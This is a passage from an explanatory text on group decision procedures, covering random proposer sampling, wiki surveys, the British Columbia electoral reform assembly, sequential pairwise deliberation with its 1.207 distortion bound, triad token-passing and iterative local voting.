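A minority option is less likely to win when everybody votes than when only the proposers do. Suppose 90 per cent of residents want A and 10 per cent want B. If five residents chosen at random make proposals and the whole city votes, B can win only if all five want B, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If only those five vote, B wins whenever at least three of them want it, which has a probability of about 1 in 117. In general, a vote restricted to the sample needs 2k − 1 people to give the kind of guarantee that k proposers give with a general vote.

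Fain, Fan and Munagala tested both versions on data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, which let residents vote in 2015 on how to spend $600,000. Each of 945 voters chose their favourite set of projects within the budget from a list of 23. The simulation treated these sets as ideal points and measured the distance between two sets by how much of the budget, or how many projects, they had in common. Over 1,000 runs, the procedures with several proposers chose sets that were closer on average to the voters' favourites than random dictatorship did, and their results varied less. A vote by the sample needed a larger sample than a general vote to do equally well. But the Cambridge voters never compared one another's budgets, so the simulation had to assume that they would prefer whichever budget was closer to their own.

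None of these methods would help the committee with the 100 clauses. Every member drawn would propose the plain text plus their own clause, so the total distance between the outcome and the members' preferred texts would be 198, no matter how many members propose or who votes. Random sampling protects the group against eccentric proposals, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to propose their own second choice.

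### Wiki surveys in New York and at the OECD

People who see other proposals may respond with new ones. Salganik and Levy built a website, All Our Ideas, that lets them do this during a vote. The organiser enters a question and some initial ideas. Each respondent sees two ideas at a time, picks the better one and continues for as long as they like. At any time they can look at the current results or add an idea, which joins the pool if the organiser approves it. The site shows pairs with few votes more often, so that ideas added late can catch up in votes.

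In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office asked residents on the site how to make the city greener, as input for its sustainability plan. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, used the site that autumn to ask what education needed most.

| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses | 31,893 | 28,852 |
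| Organiser's initial ideas | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas from participants | 464 | 534 |
| Of these, approved | 244 | 231 |
| Participants' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

Ideas are ranked by score, the estimated chance that an idea would beat a randomly chosen other idea for a randomly chosen respondent. Participants supplied most of the top ten in both surveys, but they also supplied about 91 per cent of the ideas in New York's final pool and 81 per cent of those in the OECD's. An individual idea was more likely to reach the top ten if it came from the organiser. In New York, 2 of the organiser's 25 ideas did so, compared with 8 of the 244 from participants. Salganik and Levy found that participants' ideas were far more numerous, and that their scores were lower on average but varied more. This suits an organiser looking for a few excellent ideas, since the poor ones do little harm beyond taking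 up the votes needed to rule them out.

Some of the successful ideas were new to the organisers. One New York participant suggested plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they would not run their engines in port. An official said the idea connected energy and freight, which the office handled separately. In other cases, participants mainly changed the wording. New York's highest-scoring idea was to protect drinking water by banning fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, in the area that supplies the city. The Mayor's Office already talked about protecting that area, but in more general terms. At the OECD, an official said the organisation would never have come up with a phrase like "Teach to think, not to regurgitate", and that staff liked it.

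Neither organiser drew a random sample, and New York publicised its survey at community meetings and on social media, so the scores can't show how the rest of the city or the world's teachers would have voted. The organisers also kept considerable control over the ballot, rejecting about half of all submissions as inappropriate or duplicate. In any open ballot, near-duplicate proposals can affect which one wins.

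A survey of this kind also ranks ideas one at a time, even when the group must choose a combination, such as a budget. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) points out that asking people to choose between two ideas may be the wrong question when they can support both. Respondents who have seen many of the ideas can submit a package that combines them, or a plain text that leaves out everyone's special clause, but the site doesn't prompt them to.

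### The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly

In the Canadian province of British Columbia, a group of citizens wrote a proposal and all voters decided whether to adopt it. The government asked the group to compare ways of electing the provincial legislature and to recommend either keeping the existing system or adopting a new one. Under the existing system, each district elected the candidate with the most votes. As a result, the opposition won 42 per cent of the vote in 2001 but only 2 of 79 seats.

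*Making Every Vote Count* (2004) is the report of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform. After eleven months of study, 50 public hearings and 1,603 written submissions, the assembly recommended BC-STV, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. The assembly wanted parties to win seats in proportion to their votes, which works best in districts that elect many members, but it also wanted every community to have its own representatives. It therefore proposed districts with two or three members in the thinly populated north and south-east and four to seven members elsewhere. A ballot that listed only standard electoral systems would not have included this arrangement.

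The referendum of 17 May 2005 asked voters only whether the province should change to BC-STV, yes or no, and offered no other reforms. The result would bind the government only if "yes" won at least 60 per cent of all valid votes and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. Elections BC, in *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005), reported 57.69 per cent in favour and a majority in 77 districts. The province kept its old system because the "yes" vote was below 60 per cent.

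If people voted for whichever system was closer to their ideal, the size of the majority limits how wrong either decision could have been. Adopting BC-STV could have left voters, on average, at most about 2.5 times as far from their ideals as keeping the old system. Keeping the old system could have left them up to 3.7 times as far away as adopting BC-STV. The 60 per cent rule therefore led to the decision with the weaker guarantee. This calculation leaves out the cost of changing systems, which is one reason a government might require more than a bare majority to replace an electoral system.

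The vote also can't show whether the assembly had found the best reform, because a "no" could come from someone who liked the existing system or from someone who wanted a different reform. In a second vote on the proposal in 2009, only 39.1 per cent supported it, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

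## Running sequential deliberation between pairs

In the committee where all 100 members wanted the same text plus one clause of their own, nobody had a reason to submit the shared text alone. When two members must agree on a single version, each has a reason to suggest it, because they can give up their own clause in return for the other doing the same. Sequential deliberation uses bargains like this to produce new options, one pair at a time.

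### The protocol

Fain and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The organiser picks one person and takes their ideal point as the first *disagreement alternative*, the outcome that stands if the people bargaining fail to agree.
2. She draws two people at random and shows them the disagreement alternative.
3. The two people bargain. They can agree on any alternative, whether or not anyone has mentioned it before.
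4. Their agreement becomes the disagreement alternative for the next pair. If they reach none, the old one stays in place.
5. After a set number of rounds, the group adopts the latest outcome.

The organiser draws from the whole population every time, so someone may bargain more than once. If the same person is drawn twice in one round, the outcome of that round is their ideal point. Nine rounds need at most 19 people, including the one who supplied the starting point. The organiser doesn't have to know what the options are, and nobody has to rank them.

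Fain and colleagues chose pairs for two reasons. They knew of no online platform on which large numbers of people had successfully deliberated and decided on complex issues. Economists also have a clear theory of bargaining between two people, but not of bargaining in larger groups, because larger groups form coalitions. If everybody bargains at once, the talks may achieve nothing. Suppose some people want the outcome at one end of a line, the rest want the outcome at the other end, and the disagreement alternative lies in between. Any move away from that alternative makes somebody worse off, and that person refuses it.

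### What two people agree on

To predict the result of a bargain, Fain and colleagues use a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let a be the disagreement alternative and write d(u, o) for the distance from person u's ideal point to an outcome o. The two people, u and v, choose the outcome with the highest *Nash product*:

(d(u, a) − d(u, o)) × (d(v, a) − d(v, o)).

Each factor is one person's gain from agreeing, and neither may be negative. Nash showed that only this choice meets four conditions: neither person could do better without the other doing worse, the two are treated symmetrically, changing the units of one person's gains doesn't affect the choice, and neither does removing an option they would not have chosen. His argument assumes that people can blend any two outcomes. Fain and colleagues also apply the formula to lists of separate projects.

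Suppose two members of the residents' association bargain over the annual fee. One would ideally pay $40 and the other $100, and there will be no fee if they fail to agree. At $40 each of them gains 40, so the product of their gains is 1,600. At $50 the gains are 30 and 50, and the product is 1,500. At $30 it is 900. They settle on $40 because it gives the largest product. If the fee would be $70 without an agreement, they leave it there, because any change would make one of them worse off. In both cases the result is the median of the two ideal fees and the disagreement alternative.

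This holds on every median graph. Let M be the median of the two ideal points and a, and let g be the distance from a to M. Since M lies on a shortest path from a to each ideal point, moving from a to M brings each person closer to their ideal by g, so the product of their gains is g². No outcome gives a larger product, because the two people's distances from any outcome add up to at least the distance between their ideal points, and at M they add up to exactly that. Their gains therefore total at most 2g, and two non-negative numbers that total at most 2g have a product of at most g².

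Other outcomes may also reach g². Fain and colleagues assume that people then choose M, the outcome closest to the disagreement alternative. On a list of yes-or-no projects, this means a project goes ahead if both people want it and is dropped if neither does. If they disagree, the project stays as it is in the disagreement alternative.

The tie-breaking assumption matters a great deal. Suppose two committee members bargain over a third member's version of the text. They could drop all three clauses, leaving the plain text, or drop only the third member's clause and keep their own two. Either way, each ends up one clause from their ideal, so they have no selfish reason to prefer the plain text. But the total distance for the whole committee is 100 for the plain text and 296 for the text with two clauses. Goyal, Sakshuwong and colleagues (2023), in *Low Sample Complexity Participatory Budgeting*,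 call the same assumption crucial for their results on budgets.

### Four rounds on five projects

Fain and colleagues trace the procedure for four people with ideal points 01100, 10100, 00001 and 11000. The starting point is 01100.

| Round | Ideal points of the pair | Disagreement alternative | Outcome | What the pair agrees on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10100 and 00001 | 01100 | 00100 | No to projects 2 and 4 |
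| 2 | 10100 and 11000 | 00100 | 10100 | Yes to 1, no to 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 00001 and 01100 | 10100 | 00100 | No to 1 and 4 |
| 4 | 01100 and 00001 | 00100 | 00100 | No to 1 and 4 |

The group ends with 00100, which is nobody's ideal point. The last pair to agree on a project determines its outcome. The pair in round 4 settled projects 1 and 4, the pair in round 2 settled project 5, and the pair in round 1 settled project 2. No pair agreed on project 3, so it remains as the starting person wanted it.

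### The bound of 1.207

The same observation gives the long-run result for any population. Let f be the share of people who want a project. A randomly drawn pair both want it with probability f², and neither wants it with probability (1 − f)². After many rounds, some pair has almost certainly agreed on the project, and the chance that the last such pair wanted it is

f² / (f² + (1 − f)²).

The procedure squares the odds. If 30 per cent of people want a project, the odds in its favour are 3 to 7 in the population, and the odds that the outcome includes it are 9 to 49, a chance of about 16 per cent.

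If the project goes ahead, a share 1 − f of the people are dissatisfied, and if it doesn't, a share f are. Weighting these by their chances gives an expected share of f(1 − f) / (f² + (1 − f)²). When f is at most 1/2, the best decision is to drop the project, which leaves a share f dissatisfied. The ratio of the two is

(1 − f) / (f² + (1 − f)²).

Random dictatorship adopts the project with probability f, and its ratio is 2(1 − f).

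| Share who want the project | Long-run chance that it goes ahead | Cost ratio, sequential deliberation | Cost ratio, random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a project that most people want, the ratios are the same with f as the share who oppose it.

Sheng (2020), in *Sequential Deliberation*, a set of lecture notes from a Stanford course, finds the worst case by differentiating the ratio's reciprocal. The ratio peaks at f = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, where it equals (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, which Fain and colleagues round up to 1.208. The ratio is lower for smaller minorities because two of their supporters are rarely paired with each other. It is also lower for an almost even split because the wrong decision, though likely, is only slightly worse than the right one.

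The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its parts, so the plan's ratio is a weighted average of the projects' ratios and can't exceed 1.207 either. The same argument shows that sequential deliberation is never worse in the long run than random dictatorship on a median graph. Since f² + (1 − f)² is always at least 1/2, the expected share of dissatisfied people for each project is at most 2f(1 − f), which is the expected share under random dictatorship.

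In the committee with 100 clauses, each clause has one supporter, so f is 0.01. A clause can enter the text only if the organiser draws the same member twice in one round. The long-run expected total distance is about 101, compared with 198 for any version a member would have submitted.

The bound covers all median graphs because each can be rewritten as a list of yes-or-no questions without changing any distance. For points on a line, each question is whether the outcome should be above a given level. In the residents' association, two of the five members want a fee above $40, so the long-run chance of the $100 fee is 4/13, or 31 per cent, and otherwise the fee is $40. The expected social cost is about 138, or 1.15 times the lowest possible. In a vote between the two fees, $40 would have been certain to win. Bargaining also can't produce a new fee here, because the median of three points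 on a line is always one of the three. It produces compromises that nobody started with only where the alternatives branch or have more than one dimension.

Some populations reach the bound. Tu and Goel (2026) show in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* that the ratio is exactly (1 + √2)/2 if about 71 per cent of people are at one end of a line and 29 per cent at the other. If people are spread evenly along the line, the ratio is π − 2, or about 1.14.

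### Why nine rounds are enough

The starting point affects a project only until a pair agrees on it. If two organisers begin with different plans but draw the same pairs, their decisions on a project will match from the first round in which a pair agrees on it. A random pair disagrees with probability 2f(1 − f), which is at most 1/2, so the chance that no pair has agreed after t rounds is at most 1/2^t, or 1/512 after nine rounds. This bound doesn't depend on the number of people or projects.

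A starting plan could contain something that almost nobody wants, such as a project with one supporter in a thousand. Keeping it would make the cost ratio very high, but it survives a round only if the organiser draws one of its few supporters, which happens about once in 500 rounds. The chance that it remains adds about 2 to the cost ratio after one round and only 0.004 after two.

Fain and colleagues prove that after t rounds the expected ratio is at most 1.208 + 6/2^t, whatever the starting point. With nine rounds the second term is about 0.012, so the total is just under 1.22. This bound is cautious, and an exact calculation of the probabilities shows that six rounds are enough to get below 1.22 from the worst possible starting point, or four if the starting point is the ideal of a randomly drawn person.

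Further rounds hardly lower the average, and the outcome still depends partly on chance. A project that 30 per cent of people want still goes ahead about one time in six. An organiser who dislikes this can run several separate sequences and compare where they end. Fain and colleagues mention that a planner could base the final decision on the spread of outcomes.

### Stopping after one round, or choosing the pair

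If the group stops after one round, each project goes ahead when at least two of three random people want it. The worst ratio is then 1.316, which occurs for projects that about 23 per cent of people want. Continuing would lower the ratio for those projects to 1.19.

Choosing the three people carefully can't reduce 1.316 either. To prove this, Fain and colleagues imagine a large population and many projects. Each person wants each project with a probability of 23 per cent, independently. The best plan is to fund nothing, because no project has majority support. But in any group of three, at least two people will want about 13 per cent of the projects. With enough projects, no group of three differs much from the rest, so there is no good group to choose.

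A similar argument limits every procedure that ends with an agreement between two people. Their agreement should lie on a shortest path between their ideal points, since otherwise they could find something better for both. It must therefore include every project they both want. Suppose each person wants each project with a probability of 1/4. The best plan is again to fund nothing, but any two people both want about 1/16 of the projects, so their agreement funds those. Even if the organiser knows everybody's wishes and picks the best pair and the best plan between them, the cost ratio is 1.125. Sequential deliberation gives 1.2 for the same population, and the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's wishes.

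### When the alternatives have no median

Outside median graphs, Fain and colleagues can guarantee only a ratio of 3. Let i and j be the last two people to bargain. If their agreement lies on a shortest path between their ideal points, their distances from it add up to no more than their distances from the best alternative. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the agreement and the best alternative is then at most the sum of i's and j's distances from the best alternative. Over random draws of i and j, that sum averages twice the average person's distance from the best alternative. Each person's distance from the agreement exceeds their distance from the best alternative by at most the distance between the two outcomes, so the expected average distance from the agreement is at most three times the average distance from the best alternative.

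The ratio can come close to 3, as it did when small groups each named a plan tailored to their members. If every pair has a tailored plan that is slightly better for the two of them than a common plan but far worse for everyone else, every pair will choose its own. Random dictatorship would do better here, with a ratio of about 2. Fain and colleagues call their example contrived because it needs a separate tailored plan for every pair. An organiser might still worry if the budget is large enough for any two people to fund each other's favourite projects and leave everyone else worse off.

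Results can also be much better when the group is dividing a budget. In a simple model, each person wants the whole budget for one project, and the group can divide the money in any proportion. Each person's cost is the share of the budget that goes to other projects. When supporters of two projects bargain, they cut all funding for the other projects. If the disagreement alternative gives their projects shares x and y, the first project gets (1 + x − y)/2 and the second gets the rest. Two people whose projects currently get nothing therefore split the money equally.

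Suppose 50 of 100 people want a gym and the other 50 each want something different. In the long run, bargaining gives the gym an average of about 66 per cent of the money. The social cost is then about 4/3 of the minimum, which comes from giving the gym everything. Fain and colleagues prove that 4/3 is the worst case for this model, while the ratio for random dictatorship can approach 2. They also point out that a vote would find the lowest-cost outcome, because the organiser need only count each project's supporters. Some members would surely prefer the higher-cost outcome, since it leaves about a third of the money for the half of the group that doesn't want a gym.

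### Budgets that people want to split

Goyal and colleagues let people divide their ideal budgets among several projects. The medians for each project, taken separately, may add up to more or less than the budget. Suppose one bargainer wants everything for the first of three projects, the other wants everything for the second, and the disagreement alternative gives the three projects 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The medians are 25, 25 and 0, which leaves half the budget unspent. The two people share the remainder equally, so the first two projects get 50 per cent each and the third gets nothing. If the medians add up to more than the budget, the two people make equal cuts instead.

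Such a bargain doesn't specify exactly which projects gain or lose, so Goyal and colleagues choose at random, with larger expected changes for projects with more room to move. They prove that the distortion after one round is then at most 1.66 and can exceed 1.38. This result depends on the disagreement alternative. If the organiser just blends the ideal budgets of two random people, the distortion is 2, the same as for random dictatorship, even if she sees everyone's ballot before choosing the proportions. It is still an open problem how much additional rounds would lower the distortion.

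The proof of the 1.66 limit compares the procedure with an impossibly strong alternative, which can choose a separate best budget for every group of six voters. If the procedure's social cost is at most 1.66 times the alternative's for every group of six voters, the same limit holds for a population of any size. This reduced the proof to 1,244 cases, which a computer solved.

They also simulated up to ten rounds with real ballots from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. The ballots came from Boston, Cambridge, Greensboro and Rochester, which each had between 512 and 4,482 voters. The program picked a random ballot as the starting point and calculated the Nash outcome for each random pair. Over 10,000 runs per city, average distortion levelled off within three rounds. In Cambridge, the variation in how much money each project received also levelled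 off within three rounds. These voters had chosen from fixed lists of projects, so the simulation tested how well pairs combine known projects but could not test whether they would think of new ones.

Bargaining can also account for links between projects, which are lost when votes are counted project by project. Suppose a community is buying computers, and hardware is useless without software. Goyal and colleagues prove that if at least one of the two people bargaining has an ideal budget that funds hardware and software equally, the budget they agree on will too. The same is true of projects that would duplicate each other, such as paying two companies for the same work. The organiser doesn't need to know about these links as long as the people bargaining do.

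### Wasteful and extreme outcomes

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no alternative is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else. Two people who bargain well will reach an outcome that is efficient for the two of them, but it could still be inefficient for the group. Fain and colleagues prove that on a median graph the outcome is always efficient for the group if the starting point is somebody's ideal.

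The example with four people and five projects shows why. Suppose another plan were at least as good as 00100 for everyone. The last pair agreed to reject projects 1 and 4 and disagreed on the other three, where any change would help one of them exactly as much as it hurt the other. Including project 1 or 4 would therefore leave at least one of them worse off, so the other plan must reject both. The same reasoning, applied backward through the earlier rounds, shows that it must match 00100 on project 5, which the second pair settled, and on project 2, which the first pair settled. Only project 3 remains, and dropping it would hurt the person who supplied the starting point, so the other plan must be 00100 itself.

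Efficiency is a weak requirement. Any one person's ideal point meets it, however unpopular with the others, so random dictatorship is efficient too.

Squared distortion distinguishes the two procedures better because it gives extra weight to rare, very bad outcomes. It is about 2 for sequential deliberation in the earlier example, where 99 people want A and one wants B, and 99 for random dictatorship, whose figure grows without limit as the majority gets larger. Fain and colleagues prove that squared distortion under sequential deliberation is at most 41 in any space. They also state, without printing the proof, that it is at most 3 on median graphs. The chance that the outcome's total distance from people's ideals is at least ten times the minimum is then at most 3 per cent on a median graph. In other spaces the same calculation gives a limit of 41 per cent, and Random Referee has a tighter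 limit on squared distortion, 21. A bargain ends far from the best alternative only if at least two of three points (the two people's ideals and the disagreement alternative) are far from it.

### If people don't bargain as Nash predicts

All the results for median graphs assume that a pair leaves each disputed project as it is in the disagreement alternative. If the pair instead tossed a coin for each disputed project, a project supported by a fraction f of people would go ahead with probability f² + f(1 − f) = f. This is the same probability as under random dictatorship, so deliberation would no longer have any advantage over it.

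A pair that fails to agree does less damage. The old outcome stands and the group wastes a round, but each outcome's long-run chances stay the same if all pairs are equally likely to fail. If pairs with opposite views fail more often, like-minded pairs will have more influence on the result.

In *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*, Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023) note that behavioural studies have found people departing from Nash's prediction, and they simulated the effects. They placed 300 people in three clusters on a line and ran ten rounds, 1,000 times for each kind of bargaining. With exact Nash bargaining, the average distortion was 1.16. When the more selfish person in each pair pulled the outcome towards their own ideal point, the average rose to 1.24, above the theoretical limit, and rounds after the first brought no significant improvement.

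Dharan and colleagues conclude that the procedure is quite sensitive to how people bargain, but the pull in their simulation was strong. With the numbers they chose, it typically moved the outcome by about a tenth of the entire line, twice the standard deviation of a cluster. An average of 1.24 under those conditions is still well below 2, the worst case for random dictatorship.

### If the current outcome influences people

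The basic model also assumes that people's positions don't change. In Tu and Goel's example, a research lab's professor drafts a set of rules, and pairs of students then revise it. A student might hesitate to rewrite a text that already looks official. Tu and Goel model this as anchoring, in which each person moves a fixed fraction of the way from their ideal point towards the current outcome before bargaining.

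Anchoring prolongs the influence of the starting point. Suppose two sequences start at opposite ends of a line and use the same pairs. Without anchoring, nine rounds are enough to reduce the expected gap between them to 1/512 of the line. If people move halfway towards the current outcome, the same guarantee takes 22 rounds, and if they move 90 per cent of the way, it takes 122. An anchored group that stops after nine rounds may therefore end up close to the professor's draft.

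Tu and Goel prove that on a line, stronger anchoring never raises the long-run expected cost, with cost still measured from people's original ideal points. When anchoring is stronger, each pair makes a smaller change, so the outcome reflects the views of many pairs instead of the last few. For people spread evenly along the line, moving halfway lowers the distortion from 1.14 to at most 1.06.

The worst case remains (1 + √2)/2. With 71 per cent of people at one end and 29 per cent at the other, the unanchored outcome jumps between the two ends. Strong anchoring makes it settle about 15 per cent of the way from the larger group to the smaller one. The expected distance between people's positions and the outcome is exactly the same, but the group gets a predictable compromise. These results assume that everybody anchors equally strongly.

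Dharan and colleagues also tested a version in which each bargain permanently moved both people's views towards each other and towards the disagreement alternative. The average distortion was 1.17, almost the same as with fixed views. At most 20 of the 300 people took part in the bargaining, so most people's views did not change.

### If the draws are not random

An organiser who relies on volunteers may lose much of the benefit. Suppose 30 per cent of people want a project and are twice as likely as the others to turn up. The odds that a participant supports it are then 6 to 7 instead of 3 to 7. The procedure squares these odds, so the odds that the project goes ahead are 36 to 49 instead of 9 to 49. This raises its chance of going ahead from 16 to 42 per cent, and the cost ratio from 1.21 to 1.56. If supporters are three times as likely to turn up, they outnumber opponents among the participants,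 and the procedure makes the project more likely to go ahead than if one randomly chosen participant decided.

Whether the organiser can draw the same person twice in one round matters only in small groups. Suppose two members of a group of five want a project and the other three oppose it. If she always draws two different people, one pair supports the project and three pairs oppose it, so the long-run chance that it goes ahead is 25 per cent. If she can draw the same person twice, the chance is about 31 per cent. A small committee should therefore use two different people. For one round of budget bargaining, Goyal and colleagues find that the effect of repeated draws on distortion is inversely proportional to the number of voters.

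### No trials with people yet

Fain and colleagues left experiments with people to future work and warned of practical hurdles. Dharan and colleagues called for such experiments again in 2023. They argued that existing experiments on single bargains may not be a reliable guide, because people could behave differently over 20 or 30 rounds as they see how the game develops. No published trial of the full procedure appears to have followed, and Tu and Goel's 2026 results also come from proofs and simulations. So there is no direct evidence on whether real pairs would leave disputed matters alone, or whether two students arguing about a gym would come up with the dining hall.

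## Other ways to build a proposal step by step

Under sequential deliberation, a project that 30 per cent of people want goes ahead about one time in six, however many rounds the group runs. Every pair comes from the whole population, so the project's supporters are as likely to meet each other in the hundredth round as in the first. In *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, Goel and Lee (2016) instead use groups of three and let each decision change who takes part in later ones.

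### Groups of three that pass on their votes

Each person starts with one token, which works like a vote that they can hand on.

1. The organiser draws three tokens at random, and the people holding them meet.
2. The three agree on one person to represent them, who may be someone outside the group.
3. Each of the three gives that person a token.
4. The organiser repeats this until one person holds every token. The group then adopts that person's ideal point.

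The three decide by majority rule. One of them starts as the candidate and another proposes an alternative. All three vote, and whoever loses makes the next proposal. The meeting ends when the proposer moves to end it and a majority agrees. On a median graph, the three should settle on the median of their ideal points, because no other option can beat it in a majority vote. Goel and Lee prove that median graphs are the only graphs on which every group of three has such an option. They also cite a 1978 experiment by Fiorina and Plott with groups of five, in which the theory that a group chooses such an option predicted the outcome better than 15 other theories.

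Suppose 60 of 100 tokens belong to people who want a gym. A triad moves a token towards the gym's supporters 43 per cent of the time and away from them 29 per cent of the time. The majority's share therefore tends to grow, and the larger it gets, the more likely it is to grow further. If the organiser drew pairs instead, a supporter would often meet an opponent, and a rule that treats the two alike couldn't favour either. The majority's share would drift at random, and the gym would win 60 per cent of the time, the same as if one person chosen at random had decided.

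Goel and Lee give the exact odds in *Large-Scale Decision-Making via Small Group Interactions*, an earlier version of the work. If U of n people are on one side of a question, that side's chance of winning equals the chance of getting at most U − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. A project that 30 of 100 people want goes ahead about twice in 100,000 runs. One that 40 want goes ahead about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent under sequential deliberation. In a group of ten, a project with three supporters still has a 9 per cent chance.

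Having pairs meet in the middle doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 51 members of an association want no fee, and the other 50 want $1, $2 and so on up to $50. A fee of zero has the lowest social cost, 1,275. Any rule that treats two people alike must, on average, give them the fee halfway between their positions, so the group's average position stays at about $12.60 however many pairs meet. The expected social cost is then at least 1,435, or 9/8 of the minimum. Triads end with an expected cost only 1 per cent above the minimum. Sequential deliberation gives each pair a third point to consider, the disagreement alternative, so the proof about pairs doesn't cover it. Its long-run cost here is still about 14 per cent above the minimum.

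Triads give better results in larger groups. On median graphs, their excess cost shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the group size, while the number of meetings each person attends on average grows only with the square of log n.

Tokens can go only to people, so the group always ends with somebody's ideal point. The proof requires the median of any three ideal points to be some member's ideal. This requirement fails in the committee where 100 members each want their own clause, because nobody's ideal is the plain text. The earlier version has a variant without this restriction, in which all three people adopt the median as their new opinion. Three members with different clauses would then adopt the plain text, and it would almost certainly win. But this assumes that they change their minds, or at least argue for the shared text from then on.

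To choose a representative from outside their group, members of a triad must also know the views of people they may never have met. Goel and Lee acknowledge that learning these views takes time and tools that their model leaves out. They offer a simpler version in which each member votes for one of the other two, and a three-way tie changes nothing. On a line, the person in the middle gets two votes. In 1,000 simulated runs on a 21-by-21 grid, with five tokens per person, the exact centre won 44.7 per cent of the time and one of the nine central positions won 99.6 per cent. Goel and Lee have proofs for this version only on lines and on stars with enough people at the centre.

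### Moving one draft in shrinking steps

Voters can also improve a draft without meeting anyone. Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, show each voter the current draft of a decision made up of numbers, such as a budget. The voter changes it to whatever they like best within a limit, and the next voter starts from the result. If x is the draft and r₀ the first voter's limit, voter number t chooses their favourite new draft that satisfies

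size of the change from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ ≤ r₀/t.

The limits 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so the draft can reach any point, but they shrink fast enough for the random movements back and forth to die out. When the group is choosing a single number, each person pushes the draft up or down by the same amount, depending on whether they want more or less. The pushes balance at the median, which has the lowest social cost.

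When a proposal contains several numbers, the result depends on how the organiser measures the size of a change. She can cap the change to each item, the total of all the changes, or the sum of their squares. The cap on each item leads to the lowest social cost if a voter's dissatisfaction is the total difference between the draft and their ideal budget. The cap on squares does so if dissatisfaction is the straight-line distance, and the cap on the total does so if only the largest difference matters. A vote shows the direction in which someone wants to move but not how much they care. This doesn't matter in these three cases, because a full step is worth the same to every voter who is still far from their ideal. If people care about items to different degrees, the cap on each item leads to the median on each item, which may not have the lowest social cost.

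These results describe the very long run, with a large population whose ideal points are spread smoothly. A small first limit can make the process extremely slow. Suppose 60 per cent of a large association want a $40 fee, 40 per cent want $100, and the draft starts at $100. On average, each vote lowers the fee by a fifth of the limit. Reaching $40 would take nearly two million votes with a first limit of $20, but only about 83 with a first limit of $60. However, a large first limit gives early voters a lot of power, as Garg and colleagues saw in their pilots. They responded by averaging ten submissions before each update and lowering the limit only about every 60 submissions. If a $20 limit stayed in place that long, the fee in this example would fall to $40 after about 15 votes.

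The main experiment recruited over 2,000 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers adjusted federal spending on defence, on healthcare, and on transport, science and education, as well as income tax revenue. The site showed them the resulting deficit but did not require them to balance the budget. Each of the three caps had three separate groups of about 200 workers, and each group edited two drafts with different starting points. A tenth group stated their ideal budgets directly.

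| Cap on each voter's changes | Two drafts edited by the same group | Drafts edited by different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each item separately | Converged | Converged to the same budget |
| Sum of squares | Converged | Settled on two different budgets |
| Total of all changes | Did not always converge | Did not consistently converge |

Consistency matters because the losing side could otherwise call the result a fluke and demand another vote, but it doesn't show that the budget was good. The best evidence that it was good is that the final figures under the separate cap almost matched the medians of the budgets that the tenth group stated, except on healthcare. However, that group's most common answer for every item was the slider's starting value. The workers were also giving opinions on a budget that nobody would adopt.

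Workers took less time to adjust two drafts under any of the caps than to state one ideal budget and how much they cared about each item. The separate cap was the quickest to understand and use. Many workers made smaller changes than the cap allowed even when the draft was far from their stated ideal, which suggests that they were indifferent among a wide range of amounts. They used 74 per cent of the allowed change on the two items they ranked most important and 61 per cent on the two they ranked least important.

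The voters could produce a combination of amounts that nobody had proposed, but they could not add an item to the budget. In the campus example, they could move money between the gym and the library, but they could consider the dining hall only if the organiser had given it a slider.

### Coalitions against the status quo

Elkind, Grossi and colleagues (2020), in *United for Change*, ask even less of most participants. Each person only has to say whether they prefer a proposal to the status quo. A proposal is acceptable to them if it is closer to their ideal point than the status quo is. Everyone backs one acceptable proposal at a time, and would rather join a large coalition behind an acceptable proposal than a small coalition behind a proposal they like more. The process succeeds if it finds the proposal that the most people prefer to the status quo and all of those people end up backing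 it.

Suppose ten residents discuss changing their annual fee. Three want to cut it by $1, three want to raise it by $1, and four want to raise it by $5. Seven of them prefer the $1 increase to no change. But if people move one at a time, and only to coalitions at least as large as their own, the four will not join the three who want the $1 increase, and those three would rather keep the current fee than pay $5 more. The four can break this deadlock by moving together to the $1 increase. When the possible proposals lie on a line, such group moves always lead to success.

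Other decisions require a new proposal. Two committee members might want the same amendment to a text, each with a different extra clause. Neither prefers the other's version to the current text, but both prefer the amendment alone, so they can merge into one coalition that supports it. Sometimes a merger fails because a few members of a coalition reject the new proposal. Elkind and colleagues therefore also allow a *compromise*, in which the members of both coalitions who like the new proposal leave to form a new coalition, and the rest stay behind. The new coalition must be larger than each of the old ones.

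| Possible proposals | Moves that guarantee success |
|---|---|
| Points on a line | One coalition joins another |
| A tree with the status quo at its root | Two coalitions merge behind a new proposal |
| Every point in a space with any number of dimensions | Compromises between two coalitions |
| Three yes-or-no projects | Compromises among up to three coalitions |
| Four yes-or-no projects | Compromises among up to five coalitions |
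| Ten yes-or-no projects | Compromises among up to k coalitions, with k between 10 and 517 |

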